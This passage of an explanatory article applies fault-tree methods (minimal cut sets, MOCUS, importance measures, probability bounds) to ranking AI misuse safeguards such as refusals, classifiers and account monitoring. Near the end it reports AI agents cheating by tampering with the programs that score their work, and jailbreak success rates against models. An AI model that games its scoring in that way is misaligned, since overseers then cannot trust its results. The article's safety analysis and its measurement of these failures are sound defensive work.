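# Minimal Cut Sets and Importance Measures for Ranking AI Safeguards

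## How a fault tree describes AI harm

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one particular harm can happen. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what would have to go wrong for it to happen, asks the same about each answer, and stops at events simple enough to assign a probability to. Engineers have drawn fault trees since the 1960s for missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and some researchers now want to draw them for advanced AI systems. Misuse is an obvious candidate because a misuser (a person or group trying to cause serious harm with an AI system) has to get past several safeguards.

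Such a tree could help an AI company decide how to budget for safeguards. The company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a separate filter over conversations and pays people to look for suspicious accounts, all of which takes money and staff time. If it can afford only one improvement this year, it has to decide which safeguard to strengthen, and whether it could drop one and lose little. A regulator faces the same questions about a wider set of safeguards, including some outside the company, such as the checks that suppliers of dangerous materials run on their customers. Failure rates alone are not enough to answer these questions. A filter that misses one dangerous request in ten looks better than a monitoring team that misses half, but how much either one matters depends on the other barriers and on whether a misuser can go around both.

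H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and the related event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study's analysts split the catastrophe into smaller, observable events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities using the logic of the diagram. This let them estimate the likelihood of an accident too rare to count. Catastrophic misuse of AI is also too rare to count, but AI safeguards lack the long failure records that pumps and valves have.

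### The example tree

The harm at the top of the diagram is called the top event. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all of the gate's inputs occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) formally defines a fault tree as a rooted directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points connected by one-way links, with a single point at the top and no loops. Every point with nothing beneath it is a basic event, and every other point is an AND gate or an OR gate. Despite the name, the graph need not be a tree, because one basic event may feed several gates. The status vector lists 1 for each basic event that occurs and 0 for each that does not. The structure function determines from this vector whether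 the top event occurs.

A small example makes this concrete. Both the tree and its six probabilities are inventions for illustration; no measurement stands behind any of them.

| Basic event | Probability per serious attempt |
|---|---|
| S: supplier screening outside the AI company fails | 0.2 |
| K: the misuser carries out the remaining work | 0.1 |
| W: the misuser gets a comparable model without safeguards | 0.05 |
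| R: the model fails to refuse | 0.3 |
| C: the classifier (an automatic filter on the conversation) fails to block | 0.1 |
| M: account monitoring fails to act in time | 0.5 |

Start from the top. Directly beneath the harm sits an AND gate with three inputs. The misuser must get past the suppliers (S), must be able to do whatever work the AI system cannot do for them (K), and must have had useful help from a model. That third input is itself an OR gate, since there are two ways to get the help. One is to find a comparable model that has no safeguards (W). The other is to get the help from the company's own model, which takes a further AND gate: the model fails to refuse, the classifier fails to block, and the monitoring team fails to act in time. In one line:

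Harm = S and K and (W or (R and C and M)).

The logic treats all six basic events alike, although only four are safeguard failures, meaning that a given safeguard does not stop a given attempt. The other two, K and W, are successes by the misuser, and the company has little direct control over either.

Six events that can each occur or not make 64 possible status vectors, nine of which end in harm. Many of the nine include events that the harm doesn't require. For example, if the misuser already has an unprotected model, it makes no difference whether the classifier also failed. Removing the unnecessary events leaves the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm.

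To get a probability, work upward from the bottom. The example assumes that the events are independent, so that knowing whether one occurred tells an analyst nothing about the others. The inputs of an AND gate then multiply:

P(R and C and M) = 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015.

For an OR gate the probabilities add, less the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

P(W or (R and C and M)) = 0.05 + 0.015 − (0.05 × 0.015) = 0.06425.

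The topmost gate is an AND again:

P(harm) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.06425 = 0.001285.

The tree's probability of harm, 0.001285, is about one harm in 778 serious attempts. It is a risk per serious attempt, not per year or per conversation with the model. Converting it to an annual risk requires the number of serious attempts misusers make each year, which the tree does not contain. With 100 independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one harm would be about 12 percent. A measure that discourages people from trying at all would lower the annual risk without changing the probability per attempt.

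The estimate of 0.015 is also correct only if the model's refusals and the classifier fail independently. A cleverly worded request that gets past the refusals may well get past the classifier too, in which case 0.015 is too low.

### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree, starting from an initiating event and working forward to its possible outcomes. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions about what happens next, and each sequence of answers leads to its own outcome. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree that begins with the public release of a model able to write highly convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The first question is whether attackers adapt the model. If they do, the next is whether existing defences detect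 the new method, and if they don't detect it, the last is whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

The invented example also works in this form. The initiating event is a serious attempt, and the three questions that follow are, in order, whether the misuser gets useful help from a model, whether supplier screening fails, and whether the misuser carries out the remaining work. About 93.6 percent of attempts end at the first question, 5.1 percent at the second and 1.2 percent at the third. The remaining 0.13 percent end in harm, which matches the earlier probability of 0.001285.

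The event tree adds near misses. It distinguishes someone who obtained dangerous help and failed only at the supplier from someone the model turned away, and a regulator might want to count the two separately. It does not show how the answer to the first question comes to be yes, so the analyst needs the lower half of the fault tree for that, with its figure of 0.06425. Touzet and colleagues describe this combination as typical, with the event tree laying out the sequence and fault trees supplying the failure probabilities of the safety systems along it. The fault tree is more convenient for ranking safeguards because it covers a single harm and combines every listed route to it in one expression.

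### AI risk modelling in practice

European rules already push the largest AI developers towards some kind of risk model. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

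That chapter, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, leaves the choice of risk modelling method open. Under Measure 3.3, signatories will use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, but it names no technique. Under Measure 3.4, signatories then estimate probability and severity, and the estimate may be a number or a verbal score such as "moderate". A fault tree with probabilities would fit this language, but apparently a written scenario with a one-word rating would too. Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, so companies have no settled practice to follow either.

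Touzet and colleagues review the classical techniques and single out fault trees as useful for setting priorities, because the minimal cut sets show the most direct ways for a system to fail and analysts can quantify and mitigate those first. This remains a suggestion about method. Their sample tree, whose top event is an AI-driven disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, has no probabilities. It also joins its branches with AND and OR but no brackets, so a reader cannot tell whether targeted delivery to persuadable voters would be enough on its own or matters only once the fakes exist and have escaped detection. These two readings would give different priorities.

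*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) draws more heavily on nuclear and aerospace methods and changes them more. Assessors trace pathways from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, to harms in society. They then place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no failure statistics to support precise figures. A workbook combines the results into a report card. This caution is sensible, but it makes safeguards harder to rank. If a band runs from 0.1 to 1, it includes both a refusal failure with probability 0.3 and a monitoring failure with probability 0.5.

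Nuclear analysts use importance measures to rank the basic events of a fault tree. Birnbaum importance is the top event's probability if the basic event is certain, minus the top event's probability if the basic event is impossible. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of the top event's probability that involves the basic event. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which the top event's probability grows if the basic event is certain. A limited search of preprints found no published assessment of a general-purpose AI model, or of AI misuse, that computes any of the three, though such work may exist elsewhere, including inside companies.

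The closest example comes from self-driving cars. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) computes Birnbaum importance for four conditions that can cause a two-sensor perception system to miss an object: small objects, hidden objects, dense traffic and distance. In the fault tree, which treats the four conditions as independent, hidden objects rank third. In a Bayesian network, which lets one condition influence another, traffic density and object size affect how often objects are hidden, and hidden objects rank first. The network also loosens the strict AND and OR gates, so the new ranking may not be due only to dropping independence. The data do not come from a real perception system, so the ranking doesn't apply to any actual car, but the example shows that the top priority can change between models even when the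 overall rate of each condition is the same in both.

### Failures that nobody has listed

The main objection to using fault trees for AI harm is that a tree contains only the failures its author thought of. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, whereas frontier AI systems have general-purpose capabilities and operate in open-ended settings, so no one can list all the ways they might fail in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues add that AI systems can generate new failure paths themselves, and compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. They also note that a neural network does not divide into components with their own failure rates, as a power grid does.

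The point about components is a limited problem for a tree like the example, where "the model fails to refuse" is a single basic event. Testers can estimate its probability by sending the model many dangerous requests, without knowing how the network works internally, although they would have to repeat the tests for each new version. The missing routes are a more serious problem, because testing R, C and M will not reveal a way for misusers to cause the harm that the tree leaves out.

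Jackson and colleagues report a partial reply from their workshop. A model that covers only some scenarios may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. That makes it a poor basis for declaring a system safe or for checking it against a limit, since both call for an upper bound, but it can still help to identify the dominant pathways and to compare interventions. (Strictly, the lower bound holds only if what the analyst left out is routes to harm. Leave out a barrier instead, and the estimate comes out too high.)

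If the tree has missed a route to harm, the comparison between two safeguards still holds, provided the route involves neither safeguard and is independent of everything else. In the example, halving the failure rate of supplier screening lowers the probability of harm by 0.00064, while halving that of account monitoring lowers it by 0.00014. Adding the missed route raises the total probability, so both improvements are smaller relative to it, but the ratio between them stays the same.

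Suppose instead that the missing route needs no supplies and no further work from the misuser, that monitoring is the only safeguard against it, and that one attempt in a hundred would succeed by this route if monitoring failed. Halving the monitoring failure rate now prevents about four times as much harm as halving the screening failure rate, which reverses the ranking. So the ranking can hold when the list of routes is incomplete, but not if the missing routes run mainly through one of the two safeguards being compared. Monitoring seems likely to be that safeguard, because it tracks how an account behaves over time and may catch schemes that no one anticipated when setting it up, so a tree of known routes would tend to undervalue it.

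Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and checking whether they rank the interventions in the same order, even where their estimates of the damage differ. This would reveal a ranking that depends on how one analyst drew the tree, but not a route to harm that every analyst missed.

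## Minimal cut sets and single points of failure

A cut set is a set of basic events that together guarantee the top event, whatever happens to the other events. The example tree has nine cut sets, one for each status vector that ends in harm. All six events together form a cut set, and so does {S, K, W, R}. R is unnecessary in the second set because S, K and W are enough to guarantee the harm, but all three of those are needed.

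Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, define a minimal cut set as a cut set with no smaller cut set inside it. Only two of the nine qualify:

{S, K, W} and {S, K, R, C, M}.

A minimal cut set can have more events than a cut set that isn't minimal. For example, {S, K, R, C, M} has five events and is minimal, while {S, K, W, R} has four and isn't. The number of events in a minimal cut set is its order, so the route through an unprotected model has order three and the route through the company's own model has order five.

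These definitions suit trees in which one more failure never prevents the harm. Any tree with only AND and OR gates has this property, which engineers call coherence. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives an example of a tree without it. Gas leaks from a pipe and an isolation valve closes, as it should, but a relief valve then fails, pressure builds up behind the closed valve, and the pipe bursts. The causes include a success, the isolation valve closing, and software tools can give different answers for the same tree.

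A path set, by contrast, is a set of basic events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not occur. The name refers to a path to safety, not the misuser's route. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) suggests "minimal prevention sets" as a clearer name for minimal path sets. An analyst can find them by swapping every AND gate for an OR gate and vice versa, then finding the minimal cut sets of the swapped tree. The example has five: {S}, {K}, {W, R}, {W, C} and {W, M}. The company cannot secure any of them alone, because S depends on the suppliers, K depends on the misuser's abilities, and the other three all contain W. Even a perfect classifier would therefore leave a route to harm open.

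Minimal cut sets describe what could cause the harm, but after an incident an investigator wants to know what did. Caltais and colleagues connect the two through Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, which defines causes by what would have happened if some events had been different. Under the first two of the theory's three versions, every event in a minimal cut set that occurred in full is a cause. In a tree like the example, where nothing feeds more than one gate, no other basic event is a cause. Suppose S, K, W and R occur while the classifier and the monitoring hold. Then S, K and W caused the harm, and R, the model's failure to refuse, did not. Under the third version, a cause is a minimal group of events whose absence would have prevented the harm. If all six events occur, W is no longer a cause by itself, because the company's model would have supplied the help anyway. The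 causes are then exactly the five minimal path sets.

### Finding the cut sets

Checking every status vector is practical for six events, but sixty events have more than a billion billion vectors. In 1972 Fussell and Vesely proposed a shortcut called MOCUS ("method for obtaining cut sets"). In *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm* (2003), Rauzy describes it as the core of many fault-tree tools.

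The algorithm starts with a table containing only the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate all go into the same row. Each input of an OR gate goes into its own row, along with a copy of the rest of the original row. Once only basic events remain, the algorithm deletes every row that contains all the events in another row.

In the example, the OR gate is labeled "Help" (the misuser gets useful help from some model), and the AND gate beneath it is labeled "Bypass" (all three of the company's safeguards fail).

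| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Harm | |
| Replace Harm, an AND gate | S, K, Help | |
| Replace Help, an OR gate | S, K, W | S, K, Bypass |
| Replace Bypass, an AND gate | S, K, W | S, K, R, C, M |

Neither row contains the other, so both are minimal cut sets. If the analyst had also drawn a branch for a misuser who has an unprotected model and gets past the classifier, the table would have a third row, S, K, W, C. The last step would delete that row because it contains all of S, K, W.

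The finished list of cut sets can also be used to check the fault tree. In *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial for nuclear risk analysts, Weglian (2026) advises reading each set and asking whether it should cause the top event, then looking for sets that are missing. For instance, if two safeguards play the same role, they should appear in equivalent sets.

*Cut Set Analysis*, a chapter on the FaultTree software package, shows how many combinations of failures a list of minimal cut sets can reveal. Its example, from a textbook by Clifton Ericson, is an aircraft with two engines and two generators on each engine, which needs at least two working generators. The fault tree covers the ways to lose three of the four generators. MOCUS finds no minimal cut sets of order one, 108 of order three and, less expectedly, 29 of order two. One of the 29 is the failure of both engines, which is obvious in hindsight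 but easy to miss in a tree drawn around generators.

Missing it also makes the calculated probability wrong. Each engine appears in several branches, and a calculation that works upward gate by gate treats each appearance as an independent event. The result is a probability of losing power of about 0.00000005, while the cut sets give a figure about 138 times higher. The upward calculation works in the example tree for AI misuse only because each of the six events appears once.

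### When the list grows too long

Minimal cut sets multiply when OR gates sit beneath an AND gate. Suppose a more thorough analyst splits each of the company's three safeguard failures into ten separate causes, any one of which is enough to make the safeguard fail. The tree now has 33 basic events. The route through the company's model now has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cut sets, one for each combination of a refusal failure, a classifier failure and a monitoring failure. Adding two more safeguards, split the same way, would raise that number to 100,000. According to NASA, some large fault trees have had more than a million minimal cut sets.

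One remedy is to discard sets with very low probabilities, and another is to leave out long combinations. NASA's handbook gives a rule of thumb that analysts can stop developing an AND gate with four or more inputs if the tree already has combinations of one, two or three failures elsewhere, provided that the inputs share no hardware. Some analysts apply the rule from three inputs. In the example, this stricter version would leave the company's three safeguards undeveloped, because the route through W already has order three. That might be acceptable for a rough total, but it would not let the company compare those safeguards.

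A binary decision diagram, or BDD, avoids the problem by storing the tree's logic without listing the sets. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, each about whether one basic event occurs, that ends at 1 if the top event occurs and at 0 if it doesn't. For the example tree, the first two questions are about S and K, and a no to either ends the chart at 0. If both occur, the next question is about W. A yes ends the chart at 1, and a no leads to questions about R, C and M in turn. The chart then ends at 1 if all three occur, or at 0 at the first one that doesn't.

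The diagram for the 33-event tree is not much more complicated. The questions about the classifier are the same whichever of the ten refusal failures occurs, so the diagram stores them only once. It has 33 questions in total, whereas the full list has 1,001 cut sets.

A BDD also gives the exact probability of the top event, because its routes to 1 never overlap and their probabilities can be added. The six-question chart has two such routes. The route through a yes at W has a probability of 0.001 and the route through a no at W has a probability of 0.000285, which gives the same total as before, 0.001285. However, the size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is a hard computational problem. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially as well.

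To recover cut sets from a BDD, an analyst follows a route to 1 and collects the events with a yes, which form a cut set but not necessarily a minimal one. If R came first in the diagram, one route would have a yes at R, a no at C, and then a yes at each of S, K and W. That gives {R, S, K, W}, in which R is unnecessary. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) describes how to build a second diagram that represents only the minimal cut sets. The construction removes from the "yes" side of each event whatever the "no" side already covers.

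NASA recommends using both binary decision diagrams (BDDs) and minimal cut sets. BDDs calculate probabilities faster and more precisely, while people can read and debate a list of cut sets.

### Single points of failure

A minimal cut set of order one is a single point of failure, an event that can cause the top event by itself. NASA says these events are often weak links and a focus for upgrades. Weglian's tutorial gives an example with five minimal cut sets: {A}, {B, E}, {C, D, E}, {C, D, F} and {B, C, F}. The top event has a probability of 0.0101. Making A impossible reduces that probability to 0.000103, about a hundredth of its original value. Making C impossible leaves it at 0.0101 to three significant figures, even though C is in three of the sets and A is in only one.

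Weglian's numbers fit a tree in which every event has a probability of 0.01. A set of order one then has a probability of 0.01, a set of order two 0.0001, and a set of order three 0.000001. When events are about equally likely, sorting the sets by order also sorts them by probability, so the analyst can rank them from the tree diagram alone.

US nuclear regulation has long used a version of this idea, the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components has failed. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, lists such criteria among the traditional conventions of reactor safety. In terms of cut sets, once an accident has begun, the safety system must have no cut set made up of a single component failure.

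The example tree has no single point of failure for the harm itself, since its shortest minimal cut set has order three. But whether an event is a single point of failure depends on which top event the analyst chooses, and any gate in the tree can serve as one. For the gate "the misuser gets useful help from a model", the minimal cut sets are {W} and {R, C, M}, so W is a single point of failure. A regulator who mainly wants to keep dangerous help from misusers should therefore treat W as an urgent concern, while one who counts completed harms can be somewhat reassured by S and K.

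If we narrow the event further, to the company's own model giving the help, only {R, C, M} remains. A company could therefore truthfully say that its safeguards have no single point of failure, even though a misuser could get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere.

### What extra layers do

Defence in depth, or layering, means using several barriers against the same harm. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends it for systems built on large language models. In a fault tree, a new layer adds an event to some minimal cut sets and leaves the others unchanged. The table below adds the example company's safeguards one at a time.

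| Company safeguards | Minimal cut sets | Lowest order | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {S, K} | 2 | 0.02 |
| Refusals | {S, K, W}, {S, K, R} | 3 | 0.0067 |
| Refusals and classifier | {S, K, W}, {S, K, R, C} | 3 | 0.00157 |
| Refusals, classifier and monitoring | {S, K, W}, {S, K, R, C, M} | 3 | 0.001285 |

With no safeguards on the company's model, nobody needs an unprotected one, so the first row omits W. The first safeguard raises the lowest order from two to three. The lowest order then stays at three, because each further safeguard lengthens the route through the company's model but not the route through W. The probability of harm cannot fall below 0.001, the risk from the route through W alone, however many safeguards the company adds.

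Adding the classifier cuts the probability of harm by about three quarters, because without it the company's model is by far the easier place to get help. Monitoring cuts the remaining risk by about 18 percent. The "lowest order" column doesn't show either reduction because it reflects only the shortest cut set.

Counting layers can also mislead. Suppose a company's safety report lists refusals, a classifier and account monitoring, but the monitoring team looks only at conversations that the classifier has flagged. A request that gets past the classifier then gets past the team too, so monitoring adds no barrier of its own. The minimal cut set is {S, K, R, C}, with order four instead of the five a reader might infer from the report. To check for single points of failure, an outsider needs to know which safeguards can stop an attempt by themselves, which depend on each other, and which routes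 they cover. A published list of minimal cut sets would supply much of this without detailing how each safeguard works.

### A weakness that two safeguards share

The refusals and the classifier might also fail together from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if the company trains both on the same data, a gap in that data could leave both unable to recognise the same kind of dangerous request.

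To include it, the analyst replaces R in the tree with "R or shared weakness" and C with "C or shared weakness", so that R and C now stand for separate failures. MOCUS then produces four rows for the route through the company's model:

- S, K, R, C, M
- S, K, R, shared weakness, M
- S, K, shared weakness, C, M
- S, K, shared weakness, shared weakness, M

The last row contains the same event twice, so it shortens to {S, K, M, shared weakness}. The second and third rows each contain that set plus one other event, so MOCUS deletes them. The complete list is now {S, K, W}, {S, K, R, C, M} and {S, K, M, shared weakness}.

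The company still has three safeguards, but the shortest route past them has dropped from order five to order four. If the weakness defeated monitoring as well, the new set would be {S, K, shared weakness}, which has order three, like the route through W.

A shared weakness can matter even if it is rare. In the example, R and C occur together by chance in 3 percent of attempts (0.3 × 0.1). A weakness that affects another 3 percent would nearly double the rate at which both safeguards fail.

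The tree won't show a shared weakness that its author left out, but the cut sets can suggest where to look. NASA treats a minimal cut set containing several similar components as a warning sign, since one manufacturing defect could disable several identical valves. By the same reasoning, R and C deserve a closer look if both are neural networks that the same company trained on similar data. Monitoring may be less exposed if people make the final decisions. Gutfraind and Bier suggest scanning a language model's inputs and outputs with "multiple heterogeneous filters". This is sensible, but they don't measure how often different filters miss the same thing, and two filters from different suppliers could still share training data.

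Careless labelling can hide a shared weakness even when the analyst knows about it. NASA warns that if the same failure appears under two names, the software will count it twice. If the analyst enters the gap in the training data as both "refusal data gap" and "classifier data gap", the software will list a cut set of order five when the true order is four.

### Where ranking by order goes wrong

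A cut set's order is the number of barriers that must fail, regardless of how strong each one is. Three independent barriers that each fail half the time all fail together with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A single barrier that fails once in a hundred attempts has a failure probability of 0.01. Ranking by order favours the three barriers, although they let through more than twelve times as many attempts. At least seven of the weak barriers would be needed to outperform the strong one.

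In the example tree, ranking the cut sets by order happens to give the right answer. The set through W has the lower order and is also more likely, since W has a probability of 0.05 and the three safeguards fail together with probability 0.015. But if the refusals and the classifier were as weak as the monitoring, each of the three would fail half the time. Together they would let through 12.5 percent of attempts, and the set of order five would be two and a half times as likely as the set of order three.

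Ranking by order also can't distinguish between cut sets of the same size. Jahanian analyzes an industrial safety system with sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. All seven of its minimal cut sets have order two, so they tie. But the most likely set, in which both valves fail, has a probability of about 0.00004, roughly 160,000 times that of the least likely, and the valves account for about 95 percent of the total risk.

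A single-failure criterion has a similar weakness, because it treats a component that almost never fails like one that fails often. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (June 2005) that the Commission's staff had done a useful review of the criterion and developed some possible alternatives.

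Ranking cut sets by order is most useful when analysts don't trust the probabilities. Gutfraind and Bier think this is usually the case for systems built on language models, because the systems are new and complex and attackers adapt to the defences. They recommend qualitative methods, including fault trees. Even without numbers, an analyst can find single points of failure and see how a shared weakness would change the list of cut sets.

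However, even rough knowledge of a barrier's strength is worth using. If the company knows only that monitoring misses a large share of attempts, a cautious analyst could assume that it always fails and count the barriers again. The route through the company's model then has order four, and the only protection comes from the refusals, the classifier, the suppliers and the difficulty of the remaining work. Gutfraind and Bier expect risk managers to move towards using probabilities as data accumulate.

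## Probabilities from cut sets

Each minimal cut set is one way for the harm to happen, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its events. In the example tree, {S, K, W} has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, and {S, K, R, C, M} has a probability of 0.0003. The harm occurs if all the events in at least one set occur, so the analyst has to combine the two probabilities without double-counting the attempts in which both sets occur.

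Inclusion-exclusion does this exactly. Add the probabilities of all the sets, subtract the probability that each pair occurs together, add back the probability for each group of three, and continue with alternating signs. In the example, both sets occur together only if all six events occur, which has a probability of 0.000015:

P(harm) = 0.001 + 0.0003 − 0.000015 = 0.001285.

Two cut sets need three terms, and ten need 1,023. The 33-event version of the tree has 1,001 cut sets, which would need a number of terms 302 digits long. Most software therefore takes a shortcut.

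### Two shortcuts

The rare-event approximation adds the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores their overlap. In the example, it gives 0.0013, which is 1.2 percent too high.

The minimal cut upper bound multiplies the probabilities that each set does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0003) = 0.0012997.

This formula treats the cut sets as independent. It is exact if the basic events are independent and no event belongs to more than one set. It never exceeds the simple sum and, unlike the sum, can't exceed 1.

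Neither shortcut can give less than the exact probability in a tree with only AND and OR gates. If a success contributes to the harm, this is still true of the sum, but the minimal cut upper bound can be too low. In Jahanian's example of the gas pipe that bursts because a valve closed properly, the bound is 0.0024997, slightly below the exact probability of 0.0025.

Both shortcuts require basic events to be rare. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, put the upper limit on a basic event's probability at about 0.01. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.) Weglian considers the double counting very small when event probabilities are below 0.001, and warns that it can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

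Epstein and Rauzy illustrate the problem with a system of six components that each fail with probability 0.1. The system fails if any three components fail. It has 20 minimal cut sets with a probability of 0.001 each, so the sum is 0.02, while the exact value is 0.01585. The next step of inclusion-exclusion is to subtract, for every pair of cut sets, the probability that both occur. This gives a lower bound of 0.01009, about half the upper bound of 0.02.

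### When failures are common

All six events in the example tree have probabilities above Epstein and Rauzy's limit, but the sum is still nearly right because the two sets overlap only if W occurs and all three of the company's safeguards fail, which is unlikely with the original numbers. The overlap becomes more likely if the safeguards are much weaker and unprotected models are much easier to get, for example if R is 0.9, C is 0.8, M is 0.9 and W is 0.5, with S and K unchanged.

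| Method | Original probabilities | Higher probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event approximation | 0.0013 | 0.02296 |
| Minimal cut upper bound | 0.0012997 | 0.02283 |
| Exact | 0.001285 | 0.01648 |

Both shortcuts now overstate the probability of harm by almost 40 percent, even though each cut set still has a probability of only about one in a hundred. For the shortcuts to be accurate, the basic events therefore have to be unlikely, as well as the cut sets.

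The upper bound barely improves on the sum because the two sets share S and K. Treating the sets as independent gives an overlap of 0.01 × 0.01296, or about 0.00013, but the true overlap is 0.00648, fifty times as large. The formula counts the probabilities that supplier screening fails and that the misuser manages the remaining work twice, although each event needs to happen only once for both routes.

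Jahanian gives a tighter bound that fixes this. Take out the events that belong to every cut set, apply the upper bound to what remains of each set, and multiply the shared events back in at the end:

0.2 × 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.648)] = 0.01648.

Here 0.648 is the probability that R, C and M all occur. The result is exact because the remainders, {W} and {R, C, M}, have no event in common. If the shared weakness from the previous section were added to the tree, M would belong to two of the three sets, and the formula would again give a slightly high result.

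An overestimate of 40 percent can change which improvement looks best to the company or a regulator, because the error is not the same for every improvement. Suppose a regulator can either make unprotected models unobtainable, which brings W to zero, or improve supplier screening so that S falls from 0.2 to 0.12. By the rare-event approximation, the first option lowers the probability of harm by 0.0100 and the second by 0.0092. The exact reductions are 0.0035 and 0.0066. The approximation ranks the options in the wrong order because it doesn't account for how often a misuser without W would have got the help from the company's model anyway.

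### Measured failure rates in AI

Nuclear analysts can often use these shortcuts safely because pumps and valves seldom fail. AI safeguards fail more often, especially when someone is trying to defeat them.

One reason is that a misuser can try again. The probabilities in the example tree are per serious attempt, and one serious attempt may include hundreds of messages to the model. If a safeguard fails on 1 percent of tries and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 tries is

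1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

If testers measured a 1 percent failure rate per message and an analyst therefore entered 0.01 in the tree, that probability would be wrong by a factor of 63.

The security company Gray Swan publishes current rates of this kind in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker includes tests of how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that seek help with biological or chemical weapons. For biological weapons, the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt is 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 2.9 percent, 24 independent attempts would be enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

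Real tries aren't independent, though. A classifier that recognises a request may block it every time, and repeated tries give account monitoring more to notice, but a misuser also learns from each refusal. Results from Gray Swan's public contests suggest that success is uneven. In one set covering 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 percent broke a safeguard. That is about 1,260 messages per person, enough for practically everyone to succeed if all tries had the same independent chance. Only 1,179 people, or 26 percent, succeeded even once. Some participants may have sent only a few messages, so the figures don't separate skill from persistence, but they are a reason to measure failure per serious attempt directly instead of calculating it from the rate per message.

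The tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The margins of error are wide because the test uses only 25 scenarios and repeats each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, for example, is 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

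These cheating rates measure what an agent does on ordinary tasks when nobody asks it to cause harm, not whether it resists a misuser, so none of them can be used for R, C or M. They would fit a different tree whose top event is harm by an agent acting on its own. Even there, an average over 25 scenarios is not the rate in everyday use, because the test doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

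Other audits show how much such a rate depends on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3 percent of logs from the same family of exercises. Part of the gap comes from the different denominators, successful runs and all logs. The instructions also mattered, since Kouremetis's strictest warning against cheating lowered the rate across runs from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A fault tree should therefore state the conditions under which each probability was measured.

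Some safeguards fail nearly every time. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of tests, depending on the subject. If that model is good enough for the misuser's purpose, other companies also have a reason to assign a high probability to W.

A failure probability can also change suddenly between versions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including variants with the separate classifiers switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant without the classifiers that rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. In the example tree, R for that task fell from close to 1 to close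 to 0 in under two weeks. The variants with all safeguards on refused throughout, so a test of the complete product would not have revealed the missing layer.

The same distinction matters when an analyst takes a published break rate and enters it as R. If the testers ran the model with its classifier on, their figure already covers R and C together. Multiplying it by C would understate the probability of the harm.

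### Discarding unlikely cut sets

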